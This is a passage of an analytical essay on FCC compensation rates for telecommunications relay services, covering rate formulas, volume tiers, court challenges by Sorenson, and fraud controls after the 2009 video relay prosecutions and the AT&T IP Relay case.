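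The trouble was that the states were buying a different product. They paid for captioned calls that did not use the internet (CTS), and the FCC applied their average price to IP CTS. The Federal Register notice of June 2018 shows how far the two services had diverged:

| | 2011 | 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CTS minutes | about 40 million | 19.9 million |
| IP CTS minutes | about 29 million | 362 million |
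| Average reported cost of an IP CTS minute | $2.0581 | $1.2326 |
| MARS rate for an IP CTS minute | $1.7630 | $1.9467 |
| Rate minus cost | −$0.2951 | +$0.7141 |

The rate went from about 14 per cent below the average cost of IP CTS in 2011 to 58 per cent above it in 2017. The FCC attributed this largely to the growth of IP CTS, which let companies spread their fixed costs over many more minutes while use of the older service halved. At the 2017 volume, the excess of 71 cents a minute comes to about $259 million a year. With a proxy, the regulator doesn't have to examine costs every year, but someone still has to check periodically that the proxy is close to actual costs.

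In 2018 the FCC stopped using MARS to set rates for IP CTS. It estimated that average cost plus a reasonable profit would be between $1.38 and $1.44 a minute, but it cut the rate in stages to avoid disrupting the service, paying $1.75 in the first year and $1.58 in the second. It expected these rates to save at least $399 million compared with MARS. The FCC's *Order Denying Petition for Reconsideration of 2020 IP CTS Compensation Order* (2023) describes further cuts of about 10 per cent a year, towards average allowable cost plus a 10 per cent margin. By July 2021 the rate was $1.30.

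Switching to reported costs brought back the problem of checking them. Some captioning companies paid other companies to run their call centres and license technology to them, and reported the payments as "subcontractor expenses" with no breakdown. These expenses made up an unusually large share of reported costs. The FCC told the administrator to demand details and, where necessary, the contracts.

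MARS still sets the rates for analog relay, but falling use can now raise those rates because many states pay a flat fee for the service. If a state pays $1 million for 200,000 minutes, the average is $5 a minute, and if use halves, the average doubles to $10. The rate for TTY relay between states rose by 20 per cent in 2025 and by another 25 per cent in 2026, to $9.1713 a minute. A higher rate may be justified, because a relay centre has to stay open even when few people call. But under this formula the rate depends on how states write their contracts, and it would rise in the same way even if the centre's costs were falling.

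### Volume tiers

A large video relay company can spread its offices, software and managers over more calls than a small one, so a single average rate tends to overpay the large company and underpay the small one. In 2007 the FCC began paying a lower rate only for the minutes above certain monthly volumes. The D.C. Circuit's *Sorenson Communications, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2018) gives the initial rates as $6.77 a minute for the first 50,000 minutes in a month, $6.50 for the next 450,000 and $6.30 after that.

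These rates still relied on forecasts. In 2010 the administrator used providers' past spending instead and proposed cutting the highest tier's rate from $6.24 to $3.90 a minute. The FCC found the proposal reasonable but worried about the size of the cut, so it averaged the old and proposed rates. That set the tier's rate at $5.07, $1.17 above the administrator's figure.

The FCC's 2013 order scheduled rate cuts every six months for four years and moved the tier thresholds to 500,000 and 1 million minutes. The rates for the three tiers started at $5.98, $4.82 and $4.82, and were due to reach $4.06, $4.06 and $3.49 in 2017. The schedule gave companies several years' notice and rewarded those that cut their costs faster than the rates fell.

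At the final rates, a provider with 1.2 million minutes in a month earns $4.06 on each of the first million minutes ($4.06 million) and $3.49 on each of the other 200,000 ($698,000). The total is $4.758 million, an average of about $3.97 a minute. An extra minute brings in only $3.49, however, so the provider gains from growth only if that minute costs less than $3.49 to provide.

The FCC had intended to move to competitive bidding and a single low rate. It had planned a shared video platform so that small companies could offer interpreting without building their own technology, but it received no acceptable bids to develop it. Sorenson still had about 80 per cent of the market in 2017. The FCC therefore kept the tiers for another four years and raised the rates for smaller companies. Companies with no more than 500,000 minutes a month received $5.29 a minute. Larger companies received $4.82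 a minute for the first million minutes, $3.97 for the next 1.5 million and $3.21 beyond that, with the last rate falling to $2.63 by 2020.

| Average pay per minute | Final rates of the 2013 path | 2017 plan at first | 2017 plan from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider with 1.2 million minutes a month | $3.97 | $4.68 | $4.68 |
| Provider with 8 million minutes a month | $3.56 | $3.55 | $3.16 |

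Sorenson handled roughly eight million minutes a month in 2014. It objected that the tiered rates favoured less efficient rivals, and proposed a single rate for all providers. The FCC replied that a low single rate would drive the small companies out, while a rate high enough to keep them would give Sorenson a windfall. The D.C. Circuit accepted that reasoning in 2018. It also dismissed a petition from a video relay users' association for lack of standing. The association had told the court that Sorenson provided all its funding.

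Sorenson was right that the Fund was paying some companies more for the same call. The extra money kept alternatives available to users, and the FCC argued that competition would push the dominant company to improve its service. This argument is stronger than it might be in another industry because the formal standards for video relay are weak. A monopolist could let its service get much worse and still comply, and its callers would have no other provider to switch to.

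### Reported costs plus a margin

In 2017 the FCC also replaced the return on capital for video relay with an operating margin, a percentage added to all allowable expenses. It considers any margin from 7.6 to 12.35 per cent reasonable, based on profits in comparable fields such as government contracting and professional services. A company with expenses of $4.00 a minute could expect a margin of 30 to 49 cents a minute. Sorenson later asked for 17.8 or 22 per cent, closer to what technology and telecommunications firms earn. The FCC refused, noting that video relay has stable demand and prices that the government sets years ahead.

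This margin suits a business whose costs are mostly wages, but because it is a percentage of costs, a company earns more when its costs are higher. The FCC limits this problem by fixing rates in multi-year plans. If a company reduces its expenses from $4.00 to $3.80 a minute, it keeps the extra 20 cents until the next plan. The incentive to cut costs weakens as the next plan approaches, because higher spending in the FCC's baseline year can raise the rate for years. ZP, the second-largest video relay company, questioned some of the costs that Sorenson reported for 2022, the baseline for most of the current plan, but the FCC accepted Sorenson's explanations.

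The FCC's *Video Relay Service Compensation Formula* (2023) sets out the current plan, which runs from July 2023 to June 2028. Companies with up to 1 million minutes a month initially received $7.77 a minute. Larger companies received $6.27 a minute for the first million and $3.92 after that. Calls in which the assistant types replies for a deafblind signer earned an extra 19 cents. These rates rise each year with an index of employment costs in professional services.

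After years of cuts, the plan increased payments for video relay by an estimated $142.5 million, or 29.5 per cent, in its first year, mainly because of the shortage of interpreters. The FCC assumed that interpreter costs would be 65 per cent higher than in 2020-21, though it thought Sorenson had overstated how much relay work had to pay to compete with other interpreting jobs. The FCC pointed out that an interpreter who works from home for two hours at $50 an hour earns $100, while one who travels for an hour to and from a one-hour appointment at $90 earns $90.

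A higher rate for small companies could discourage them from growing. At the 2026-27 rates, a small provider with 1 million minutes a month earns $8.61 million. If it grew to 1.1 million minutes and moved entirely to the large-provider rates, it would earn $7.395 million, about $1.2 million less. The FCC avoided this by letting a small or new company that passes the threshold keep the higher rate on its first million minutes.

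The FCC set the 2025-26 rates in its order of July 2025, and the FCC set the current ones in June 2026:

| Service | 2025-26 | 2026-27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video relay, small provider | $8.33 | $8.61 |
| Video relay, large provider's first million minutes a month | $6.73 | $6.96 |
| Video relay, large provider's further minutes | $4.21 | $4.35 |
| Extra for video relay with typed replies | $0.21 | $0.22 |
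| IP Relay | $2.1970 | $2.2710 |
| IP CTS with an assistant | $1.40 | $1.45 |
| Extra if the assistant earns a set wage | $0.22 | $0.23 |
| IP CTS with software only | $1.05 | $0.95 |
| TTY relay between states | $7.3512 | $9.1713 |
| Speech-to-speech relay between states | $8.4822 | $10.3023 |
| CTS between states | $3.1893 | $3.3885 |

### Separate rates for software and assistants

When the FCC allowed software to produce captions without an assistant, it did not have enough cost data to set a separate rate for them. From 2021 it paid $1.30 a minute for both types. In 2023 a software-only minute cost an average of 60 cents and an assisted minute $1.04, according to the FCC order of July 2024 that split the rate. Providers therefore earned an average margin of 70 cents on a software-only minute, or 116.7 per cent of its cost, compared with 26 cents on an assisted minute.

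Software-only captions grew from about 15 per cent of IP CTS minutes in July 2021 to 85 per cent in December 2023. Some of this growth came from users, who increasingly chose software when they had the option. But assistants handled a substantially larger share of minutes at companies that let users choose than at companies that chose for them. This suggests that the single rate influenced the companies' decisions, although people who prefer assistants may also have picked the companies that offered them.

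The FCC's plan reduced the software rate from $1.17 to $1.05 and then to 95 cents, where it will stay until the plan ends in 2029. The assisted rate began at $1.35 and rises with employment costs. Companies receive a supplement, initially 21 cents, for each minute captioned by an assistant who earns at least a set wage, initially $17.20 an hour.

Splitting the rate did not immediately remove the advantage of software:

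| Per minute | Software only | With an assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost, 2023 | $0.60 | $1.04 |
| Margin at the single rate of $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.26 |
| Average cost that providers projected for 2024 | $0.65 | $1.32 |
| Margin on that cost at the first separate rates | $0.52 | $0.03 |

With the supplement, the margin on an assisted minute would have been 24 cents, still less than half the margin on software. If costs had stayed at the 2024 projections, the 2026-27 rates would give margins of 30 cents a minute on software and 13 cents on assisted captions, or 36 cents with the supplement. A company that pays its assistants the set wage would then finally have a reason to keep them. But providers have tended to overestimate future costs, so the projected margins on assisted captions may be too low.

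Several commenters wanted the FCC to adopt quality standards before changing the rates. The FCC answered that it could tell a margin of 116.7 per cent was too high without such standards. That was a good reason to cut the software rate, but it was harder to decide what assisted captions were worth without standards. InnoCaption, which uses stenographers, asked for a higher rate for this more expensive method. The FCC declined, partly because it had no definitive measurements showing that stenographers produced better captions than other assistants. The supplement depends on wages, which an auditor can check in payroll records, although higher wages do not guarantee better captions.

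### The billing gap in automated relay

The same problem now affects IP Relay, which still has a single rate. The FCC adopted the rate formula in 2022, more than two years before it certified the first fully automated services. Some apps also offer both IP Relay and IP CTS. Nagish's app lets users switch between the two during a call, typing when they want a synthetic voice to speak for them and talking otherwise.

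In 2025-26 providers earned $2.1970 for each minute of IP Relay and $1.05 for each minute of software-only captions. If a company billed a million minutes of captions as IP Relay, the Fund would overpay by $1.147 million, or by $1.321 million at the 2026-27 rates. This could happen by accident, because a call can begin as one service and continue as the other. A company could also design its app to steer people towards typing. When FCC staff certified the automated services, they warned providers not to charge the IP Relay rate for minutes that involved only captions.

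In January 2026 the FCC asked for comments on several remedies:

- It could pay the lower captions rate unless records prove that the user actually used the synthetic voice.
- Apps could log automatically when the user was speaking and when the synthetic voice was active.
- Users could choose a service at the start of the call, with or without the ability to switch later.
- The FCC could change the registration rules, the call records that companies submit or the way it audits them.
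- It could change the IP Relay rate itself.

Paying the lower rate by default would give companies a strong reason to keep good records, but the FCC would have to decide what the records must show. Suppose a user types for two minutes of a ten-minute call and reads captions for the other eight. At current rates, the company earns $22.71 if any use of the synthetic voice makes the whole call IP Relay, and $12.14 if only the two minutes of typing count as IP Relay. Under the first rule, one typed greeting could more than double the price of a call, while the second would underpay the company when a caller who cannot speak is listening to a long answer. A better test would be whether the user spoke or typed their own side of the conversation, which the app could record without keeping any of the words.

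The more direct solution is to pay for automated IP Relay based on its cost. Automated IP Relay uses the same speech recognition as software-only captions and adds a synthetic voice, which seems unlikely to account for a difference of $1.32 a minute. If the true difference were 10 cents, a million misclassified minutes would cost the Fund an extra $100,000, and companies would have little reason to misclassify them. IP Relay with human assistants would then need its own higher rate, or the cut would drive it out of the market. The FCC has said it may consider separate rates in a future proceeding, and InnoCaption suggested them in June 2026. For now, the FCC has extended the existing formula to June 2027, but it may adjust past payments once it adopts a new one.

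### The 2014 ruling on rates and quality

Sorenson challenged the 2013 rates in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that they were too low to support the service. In September 2014 the court upheld the rates but struck down the stricter speed-of-answer rule that the FCC had adopted in the same order.

Sorenson challenged the rates partly because they allowed a return on capital but not on labour, which was the main thing it sold. Judge Ginsburg answered that wages are the cost of hiring labour, just as interest and dividends are the cost of hiring capital, so a company that recovers its wages has recovered its costs. Sorenson also argued that the 11.25 per cent return was too low to attract investors and that a telephone monopoly was a poor comparison. The court agreed about the comparison but found no evidence that any relay company had struggled to raise money.

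Sorenson's most serious claim was that the rates would bankrupt every provider. The court noted that Sorenson had unusually high costs for reasons unrelated to relay. A private equity firm had bought the company and made it borrow heavily to pay the firm a dividend. Sorenson had also given users free videophones, which the Fund did not cover. The court held that the FCC could let such a company go bankrupt. Creditors might take it over, but interpreters could keep answering calls as long as the rate covered the reasonable cost of doing so.

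Sorenson had a much better argument about answer speed. The FCC had shortened the limit from 120 seconds to 30 and said this would cost nothing because companies already answered most calls that quickly. The court found no support for this claim in the record. Even if companies did answer most calls within 30 seconds, that is easier than answering 85 per cent of them within that time every day, and the FCC's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the agency had been wrong about daily performance. The only evidence on cost was Sorenson's statement that faster answers are more expensive.

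The Fund pays companies for minutes of conversation, so they earn nothing while interpreters wait for calls. But to answer quickly, a company needs interpreters who are free when a call arrives. Suppose an interpreter costs $60 an hour. If she spends 30 minutes of each hour in conversation, her time costs $2.00 per paid minute. If the company adds staff to shorten waits and she spends only 24 minutes in conversation, the cost rises to $2.50. Users were making more than 10 million minutes of video relay calls a month in 2014, so an increase of 50 cents a minute would have cost about $60 million a year.

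The court cancelled the new standard and kept the rates, rather than the reverse, partly because this was less disruptive and partly because it thought the FCC cared more about low rates. Ginsburg wrote that the agency "wanted what it thought was a free lunch" and might not want the new standard if it had to pay for it. The FCC could keep the old standard, restore the new one or choose another, provided it gathered evidence on labour costs and raised the rates to cover any increase.

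Under the ruling, any higher standard, such as an accuracy limit for captions, would need evidence of what providers must spend to meet it, and the Fund would have to pay the reasonable cost. This is fair when the regulator also sets the price, because a company that can't charge users more has no other way to recover the expense. But it gives providers considerable influence over quality rules, because they hold most of the information about costs and benefit from high estimates. A regulator could reduce that influence by first testing a proposed standard with a few companies and auditing what they spent.

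The decision rests on the FCC's own interpretation of section 225, under which the Fund reimburses all the costs of meeting the minimum standards, so it does not establish that regulators must always pay for better service. A company that sets its own prices would have a weaker claim to compensation, but a regulator would still need evidence for its statements about costs.

The FCC now has a way to adjust payments after it imposes a new requirement. A video relay provider can claim well-documented new costs that the rate did not anticipate, provided that its expenses plus its allowed margin would otherwise exceed its revenue. Suppose a company has revenue of $4.60 a minute, expenses of $4.00 and a 10 per cent margin. If a new rule adds 15 cents to its expenses, its expenses plus margin come to $4.565, so it must absorb the cost. If the rule adds 30 cents, the total is $4.73 and the company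 can make a claim. The FCC pointed to a similar procedure in 2024 when a commenter's expert objected that nobody knew what future caption standards would cost. With such a procedure, the FCC has less need to predict costs exactly, but it would presumably still need evidence that a new standard was worth its likely cost.

### Paying for more than the minimum

For many years the Fund did not cover research into features beyond the minimum standards. It also did not pay for users' equipment. The courts supported this policy. In the Tenth Circuit's 2011 decision, Judge Seymour acknowledged that unlimited money might shorten waits and put more videophones in people's homes, but wrote that the statute does not require relay "at any cost".

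Although this policy kept companies from recovering the cost of answering sooner than the limit required, Sorenson answered far sooner than it had to. It also gave away videophones at its own expense. Both helped it attract callers, and it was paid more for their minutes than those minutes cost to provide. A company will pay for an improvement itself if the profit on the additional minutes exceeds the expense.

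That incentive depends on a generous rate. Suppose an improvement costs $1 million a year and attracts 2 million extra minutes. At a margin of 70 cents a minute, it earns $1.4 million, so it is worth making. If the FCC cuts the margin to 30 cents, the same improvement earns only $600,000 and the company drops it. Overpayment therefore paid for some improvements that the Fund officially did not cover. The FCC recognised this in 2018, when it said keeping the captions rate above cost for a while would let companies continue their research.

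Competition also favours improvements that users notice. A caller can tell which company answers faster or offers a better phone, but may never learn which one makes fewer of the errors that callers don't notice. A company has even less reason to develop something that would also benefit its rivals' customers, such as a way for interpreters to join any video conference. The FCC's refusal to pay for such work probably held it back, even while waiting times stayed far below the limit.

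In 2023 the FCC began letting the video relay rate cover research that goes beyond the minimum standards. No commenter opposed this. The FCC said that it wanted companies to compete on quality and that they needed to adapt to video conferencing even where its rules did not require it. It also thought waste was less likely than in 2004. When the agency reset rates every year, a company could add research to its costs and expect a higher rate the next year. With rates fixed for five years, money wasted on research comes out of the company's profit.

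The new policy covers software that works on ordinary phones and computers, but not devices or software that tie users to one company. Sorenson argued that its own devices had sharper video and larger screens. The FCC replied that many of Sorenson's customers already used ordinary devices, as did all the customers of companies that do not distribute their own devices. The distinction is sensible because the Fund would otherwise pay for equipment that makes it harder for users to switch providers.

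Fixed rates create the opposite risk. The FCC's rates include money for a 75 per cent increase in each company's spending on engineering and research, although ZP and Convo, a smaller provider, had forecast that their spending would fall. A company receives the same payment per minute whether or not it does the research, so it can increase its profit by doing less. To discourage this, the FCC requires annual reports on each project's purpose and progress, and it may lower the rates if companies do not spend the extra money. The FCC can use these reports to check whether a company spent the money, but without quality measures it will find it hard to tell whether calls improved.

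## Controls on fraud and overuse

A company paid for every minute of relay can make money from calls that nobody needed or on which nobody spoke. Relay users never see a bill, so they have no reason to object to the charges as customers in most markets would. The FCC noted in December 2011 that video relay is free to its users and that the equipment generally is too. Telephone customers fund the service. *26 accused of defrauding program for deaf* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009) reports that they each paid between 7 and 20 cents a month in 2009, a charge so small that few people would query it. Auditors also cannot check afterward whether anyone was talking, because keeping records of conversations is banned.

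Some improper minutes are fictitious. Others come from real calls by people who are ineligible for the service, or by users who would have managed just as well without it. The last kind is the hardest to identify, since often only the user knows how much help they needed.

### The video relay prosecutions

On November 19, 2009, federal prosecutors unsealed six indictments against 26 people, most of them owners or employees of seven companies, and agents made arrests in nine states. The Justice Department's *Twenty-six Charged in Nationwide Scheme to Defraud the FCC's Video Relay Service* describes "run calls", which were made only to generate billable minutes. CBS News reported that callers rang recorded radio programmes, toll-free numbers and podcasts, and that nobody interpreted the calls. The Fund paid about $390 an hour for these calls, or $6.50 a minute.

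That price was high enough for providers to pay other companies to generate calls. According to one indictment, the owners of Deaf Studio 29, a California company, paid employees to make run calls through one relay provider, which gave the company 20 to 25 per cent of what it received for them. For an hour of silence on the line, Deaf Studio 29 would have earned between $78 and $98, and the provider would have kept about $300. A Florida company allegedly made sham "marketing calls" under the pretence of promoting video relay.

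The largest case concerned Viable Communications of Maryland, for which several of the other companies ran call centres. Its owner, John Yeh, and his brother Joseph pleaded guilty in October 2010. They admitted that from about autumn 2007 they had paid two colleagues, who paid other people to make the calls, according to the Justice Department's *Owner and a Former Executive of Indicted Video Relay Services Company*. Prosecutors said the defendants had submitted about $55 million in video relay claims, and the brothers admitted that at least $20 million of this was fraudulent, or about three million minutes at $6.50 a minute. A judge sentenced John to 108 months in prison and Joseph to 55, and ordered them to repay the $20 million, according to the department's *Maryland-Based Viable Communications, Its Owner and a Former Executive Sentenced*.

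The government estimated the losses from all six indictments at $50 million over about three years. For comparison, the whole Fund needed $740 million for 2011-12. The true losses may have been higher, because prosecutors could charge only the schemes they found.

Investigators also reported interpreters who placed calls to themselves, and callers who asked the interpreter not to relay anything. On some calls, both people on the video link hid behind privacy screens. On others, the caller had a foreign internet address and knew little or no sign language. Federal Register (2011) gives the full list. An honest interpreter would have noticed most of this within minutes, so much of the fraud depended on interpreters who took part or kept quiet.

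### Scammers on IP Relay

The IP Relay fraud involved real conversations. Thieves abroad typed orders, and assistants read them aloud to American merchants, who accepted stolen card numbers or counterfeit cheques. The service suited thieves because it was free and the merchant heard only an American assistant. Assistants also had to relay messages verbatim, keep them confidential and accept every call. These rules protect disabled callers from an assistant's suspicion, but they also protected the thieves.

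AT&T made a similar point when the Justice Department sued it in March 2012. A spokesperson quoted in BetaNews' *AT&T scammed Feds for Nigerian scammers, DOJ says* said the FCC required the company to put through every call from people who described themselves as disabled. That is a fair defence of an assistant who carried on with a suspicious call, but the government's case was about how AT&T had let the callers register.

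Two 2008 FCC orders required providers to register their callers and verify their details. Corporate Crime Reporter's *AT&T to Pay $3.5 Million to Settle False Claims Act Case* reports the government's allegations about AT&T's response. AT&T first mailed each applicant a postcard to confirm the address, but this verified only a fraction of applicants. Worried about losing calls, it switched to a looser online form. Registrations rose from about two a day to between 40 and 100, and AT&T accepted customers with names such as "nbdk" and "jhgfajhs". The government also alleged that many of AT&T's assistants knew they were relaying calls for fraudsters in Nigeria and elsewhere.

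The Justice Department's *United States Files Lawsuit Against AT&T in Telecommunications Relay Services Fraud Case* alleged that fraudulent foreign callers accounted for up to 95 per cent of AT&T's IP Relay volume. When the case was settled in 2013, the government put all ineligible calls at up to 80 per cent of the volume between December 2009 and December 2011. By either estimate, AT&T was mostly billing for people the service was not meant for. It had received more than $16 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. alleges fraud in AT&T Internet calling service for the deaf* (2012).

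AT&T paid $18.25 million to settle with the FCC, including $7 million to reimburse the Fund, and did not admit wrongdoing (*FCC says AT&T agrees to $18.25 million settlement* (2013)). It paid another $3.5 million to settle the lawsuit. The total of $21.75 million exceeded what AT&T had received by less than $6 million, but AT&T had spent money handling the calls, so the settlements probably cost it several times its profit on them.

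These sums exclude the merchants' losses. The fraud presumably hurt disabled callers too, because merchants who had lost money this way had good reason to hang up on later relay calls.

### What each control was for

The FCC adopted most of its controls on video relay in April 2011, starting with limits on who could supply the service. Certified companies had been sharing revenue with firms that the FCC did not supervise, and those firms could generate minutes that someone else billed for. Under the new rules, only a certified company could provide interpreters, route calls or prepare bills. That company also had to offer the service under its own name or a clearly identified sub-brand, so that users and auditors knew who was responsible. In July 2011 the FCC tightened certification to check that internet relay companies were qualified before they could draw on the Fund (Federal Register).

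The FCC barred video interpreters from working at home because it had found numerous incidents in which unsupervised interpreters may have helped with fraudulent calls. It also worried that relatives would overhear conversations, that homes lacked backup power, and that no colleague could take over if an interpreter fell ill. It considered requiring every call centre to be in the United States but did not, partly because of trade agreements. Instead, it required companies to report the location and staffing of each centre twice a year.

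Another rule barred companies from linking interpreters' pay or preferential shifts to the number of minutes or calls they handled. Some interpreters had earned rewards for handling more minutes, which gave them a reason to prolong or invent calls. Companies could still pay bonuses for good work or extra hours.

Providers had also found ways to create demand. In the second half of 2009, they billed at least $1.4 million for up to 232,000 minutes from remote classes, seminars and similar events. The FCC thought it highly likely that providers organised such events only to generate minutes, and it stopped paying for calls to any event in which the provider had a role. It also stopped paying for video calls that began abroad, unless the caller was a US resident who had told the provider about the trip before leaving.

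To make false claims easier to detect, the FCC required a record of each call. The record identifies the interpreter and the call centre, gives both parties' telephone numbers or internet addresses, and shows when the session and the conversation began and ended. Equipment has to capture all this automatically, so a system in which an employee presses a button to start or stop the clock does not qualify.

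These records don't include what anyone said, so they avoid the confidentiality problem. They can expose an interpreter who calls herself or a line that stays open for hours. They are much less useful for detecting a paid caller who chats with a friend, because in the records that call looks the same as a genuine one.

Companies must keep the records for five years and submit to an audit every year, or whenever the FCC asks. Payments stop automatically if a company fails to cooperate. When the administrator doubts a claim, it must tell the company within two months. The company then has two months to justify the minutes, and the FCC has eight more to decide. The burden of proof is on the company. It has already paid its interpreters and may wait a year for the money, which would be much harder for a small company than for Sorenson.

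A senior executive must also swear, under penalty of perjury, that the minutes and costs are genuine, which makes it harder for executives to blame subordinates. The FCC also barred retaliation against employees who report fraud. The AT&T case shows why this matters, since it began with a lawsuit by Constance Lyttle, a former assistant in one of the company's call centres. She received $525,000 of the settlement.

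### Registration and the user database

The 2011 rules did little to establish who the callers were. In December 2011, the FCC proposed paying video relay companies per user instead of per minute, and planned a database of users. Per-user payment would have removed the incentive to bill for fake minutes, but it would have rewarded companies for inventing users and discouraging long calls. The FCC kept per-minute payment and ordered the database in 2013.

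A video relay company now collects each user's name, address, date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security or Tribal identification number. The user certifies that she is eligible. The company sends the information to the database administrator, who verifies her identity. The company may serve her for up to two weeks while verification is pending, but it gets paid for those calls only if she passes. This benefits users, because the company bears the risk of a slow check.

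The database can detect invented identities much more reliably than false claims of deafness. A hearing person who gives a real name may well pass, although video relay has some natural protection because a caller who cannot sign has little use for it.

For IP Relay, the FCC requires only a "reasonable means" of verification, such as a returned postcard or an identity check on camera. In 2019 the FCC adopted rules for checking users of captioned calls, the service on which people spend the most time, in the same database. As of January 2026 it had still not announced that the database was ready for them, so companies have been collecting the information themselves, without the central check.

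There is little good evidence of how much these controls saved. AT&T ran an accidental experiment on registration when it relaxed its check, and its records show that applications rose at least twentyfold. Ending payment for remote events would have saved about $2.8 million a year at the 2009 rate. Simply comparing spending before and after 2011 would not show how much the other controls saved, because the FCC also cut the video relay rate in 2010.

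### Captioned phones and needless minutes

The Fund can pay for captions that nobody needs even when there is no fraud. A person with mild hearing loss may use a captioned phone when a louder phone would be enough, and a hearing husband may use his wife's captioned phone without switching the captions off.

In 2013 Sorenson gave away its captioned phones with the captions already switched on, while its competitors generally charged for theirs. Spending was far above forecast. According to FCC commissioner Ajit Pai, the agency had collected $128 million for 2012-13, had paid out $70 million in six months, and would owe another $108 million to $159 million by the end of the year. That implied a shortfall of $50 million to $101 million.

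In January 2013 the FCC issued emergency rules without first inviting comment. New users could certify their own hearing loss if they had paid at least $75 for their captioned phone, but needed a professional's certificate if they had paid less. Phones had to start every call with captions off. The final rules, issued in August, dropped that certificate. Instead, the FCC would not pay for captions on a new user's phone that cost less than $75, unless the phone came from a state programme. Users could have captions on by default only if an independent professional certified that a disability prevented them from switching captions on.

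The D.C. Circuit struck down both requirements in June 2014. In *Sorenson Communications Inc. and CaptionCall, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Brown (2014) found that the record did not show evidence of fraud, how a minimum price would deter it, or why the FCC had chosen $75. Hamilton Relay, a competitor that charged for its phones, had proposed the minimum price without offering evidence for it. Pai had pointed out in his dissent from the January order that anyone willing to pay $75 could get captions without proving a need for them.

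The economic case for the rule was also weak. At the 2013 rate of $1.7877 a minute, the $75 charge covered about 42 minutes of captions. Once buyers had paid it, they had no more reason to switch captions off than people with free phones. The rule would mainly have deterred people with little money, some of whom needed captions badly.

State data provided evidence against the captions-off rule. States that required the same setting for their own captioned phones had slightly more minutes per user than states that did not. The FCC replied that use of internet captions had fallen after the emergency rule took effect, but Brown noted that the drop was not evidence of misuse, because people who needed captions might have gone without them.

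The FCC also cited a survey in which half of the users who shared their phones with hearing people said those people never turned captions off, and another quarter said they did so only sometimes. But only 164 of the 2,014 respondents shared a phone, so the two groups made up about 6 per cent of the sample. The survey had concluded that its results did not support fraud or misuse as the source of the growth.

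The court also rejected the FCC's reason for skipping public comment. It accepted that a financial emergency might justify doing so, but found that the FCC had not shown when the money would run out, or why it could not borrow or raise contributions. Calkins (2014), in *FCC Regulations On Phone Call Captioning Held To Be Arbitrary and Capricious*, notes that this was the first time the court had expressly refused to defer to an agency's own view of the urgency.

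The ruling shows that the FCC had inferred misuse from rising costs. The same rise could have come from people who needed captions and had finally got a phone they could afford, and Congress wanted relay to reach those people. Still, the ruling does not show that needless use was rare.

### The second attempt, in 2018

The FCC tried again in June 2018, when captioned calls accounted for almost 80 per cent of the Fund's costs, according to Kelley Drye's *Next in the FCC's Sights for Alleged Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (2018). Some phones let users turn up the volume only when captions were on. Someone who only wanted more volume had to use captions too, which cost the Fund $35 for a 20-minute call at the 2018-19 rate. The FCC gave companies until December 8, 2018 to separate the two controls, both on new phones and on those already in people's homes. It also required companies to let users turn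 captions on in a single step.

This rule was much better than the captions-off default because it removed a reason to use captions needlessly without making them harder to get. The FCC still could not say how many minutes were needless, and wrote only that the growth "appears to result in part" from companies' practices. But the change burdened users so little that weaker evidence was enough to justify it.

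Companies also had to explain in their advertising and manuals that a live operator might produce the captions and that a federal fund paid for each minute (Federal Register). They had to warn, in capital letters, that federal law prohibits anyone but registered users with hearing loss from using the phones with captions on. The FCC barred practices that a company knew, or had reason to know, would encourage people to make calls they would not otherwise make or use captions they did not need. Companies had to report such practices when they discovered them, and the fund could reclaim the money. The FCC also proposed to ban advertisements for free phones, which it had not done in Lifeline, its telephone discount programme for people on low incomes.

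### The cost to honest users

The FCC usually answers complaints about these measures by saying that people will adapt. It expected most objections to the captions-off default to fade as users became familiar with the setting. In 2018 it wrote that a notice about the cost of captions would not deter anyone who truly needs them, because such a person has "every incentive" to obtain them. This is probably true of a confident user who knows she qualifies, but an older person who has only recently begun to lose his hearing may be less sure that he does, and a warning about federal law could easily put him off.

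Consumers called the captions-off default "highly disruptive". Someone who answered a ringing phone would have to find a button before she could follow the first sentence. The Hearing Loss Association of America and other groups supported Sorenson in court. Sorenson had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the groups objected to the time and effort that users would lose on every call.

The $75 charge would have fallen on people who were poorer than average. The FCC's December 2011 notice cited 2002 Census figures showing that about 26 per cent of people with a severe disability lived in poverty, compared with roughly 8 per cent of people without one. State programmes gave some low-income users free or cheap phones, which would have reduced the burden but not removed it.

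Registration is a smaller burden, which most users face only when they join or change companies. It also makes relay less like ordinary telephone service, which a guest can use on a friend's phone without registering. A hard of hearing guest who has never registered may not use the captions on that phone. In 2018 the FCC made an exception for temporary public phones in emergency shelters, where requiring registration would be hard to defend.

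Identity checks can also reject honest people, and the Fund's accounts do not distinguish them from fraudsters. If a check stops 200 false accounts that would each have billed 500 minutes a month at $4.35, it saves about $5.2 million a year. If it also wrongly rejects 1 per cent of 100,000 honest applicants, 1,000 people go without a service they are entitled to, and the money not spent on their calls looks like a further saving. A regulator that judges checks by the fall in spending will therefore overrate strict ones. To avoid this, it would need to count the rejected applicants who later prove they were eligible.

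The evidence from AT&T and Viable suggests that checks on identity and call records were worth some inconvenience, because the fraud was large. The 2013 rules on captioned phones were not worth the inconvenience they caused. The FCC could also save money without inconveniencing users, as it did in 2018 when it cut the captions rate, which reduced the profit from signing up people who did not need captions.

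### Looser rules since 2023

In 2023 the FCC relaxed three of the controls on video relay that it had adopted in 2011:

| Control | 2011 rule | 2023 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpreters at home | Not allowed | Up to 80% of a company's monthly minutes |
| Interpreters from uncertified firms | Not allowed | Up to 30% of monthly minutes |
| Calls to the United States from abroad | User must notify the company before leaving | User must notify the company before calling, and may call for up to a year |

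The FCC allowed some work from home before 2023, capped at 50 per cent. The new rule on calls from abroad was not yet in effect in January 2026 because the government had not finished reviewing the rule's paperwork requirements.

The remaining limit on home working, which keeps a fifth of minutes in call centres, is now meant to let experienced interpreters supervise new ones and to keep the service running in an emergency. In January 2026 the FCC asked whether this limit was still necessary, after Sorenson argued that no other form of relay has to maintain physical call centres. The FCC requested figures on complaints, answer times and call quality for home and office interpreters, which would be a better basis for a decision than the general worries of 2011. Privacy will be harder to assess because the records won't show whether a relative overheard a call.

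The notice also proposed replacing several routine reports:

| Current requirement | Proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Annual report on compliance with the minimum standards | A report within 60 days if the FCC asks for one |
| Twice-yearly reports on video call centres, and 30 days' notice of changes | None |
| Monthly list of home workstations | None, because call records contain the same information |
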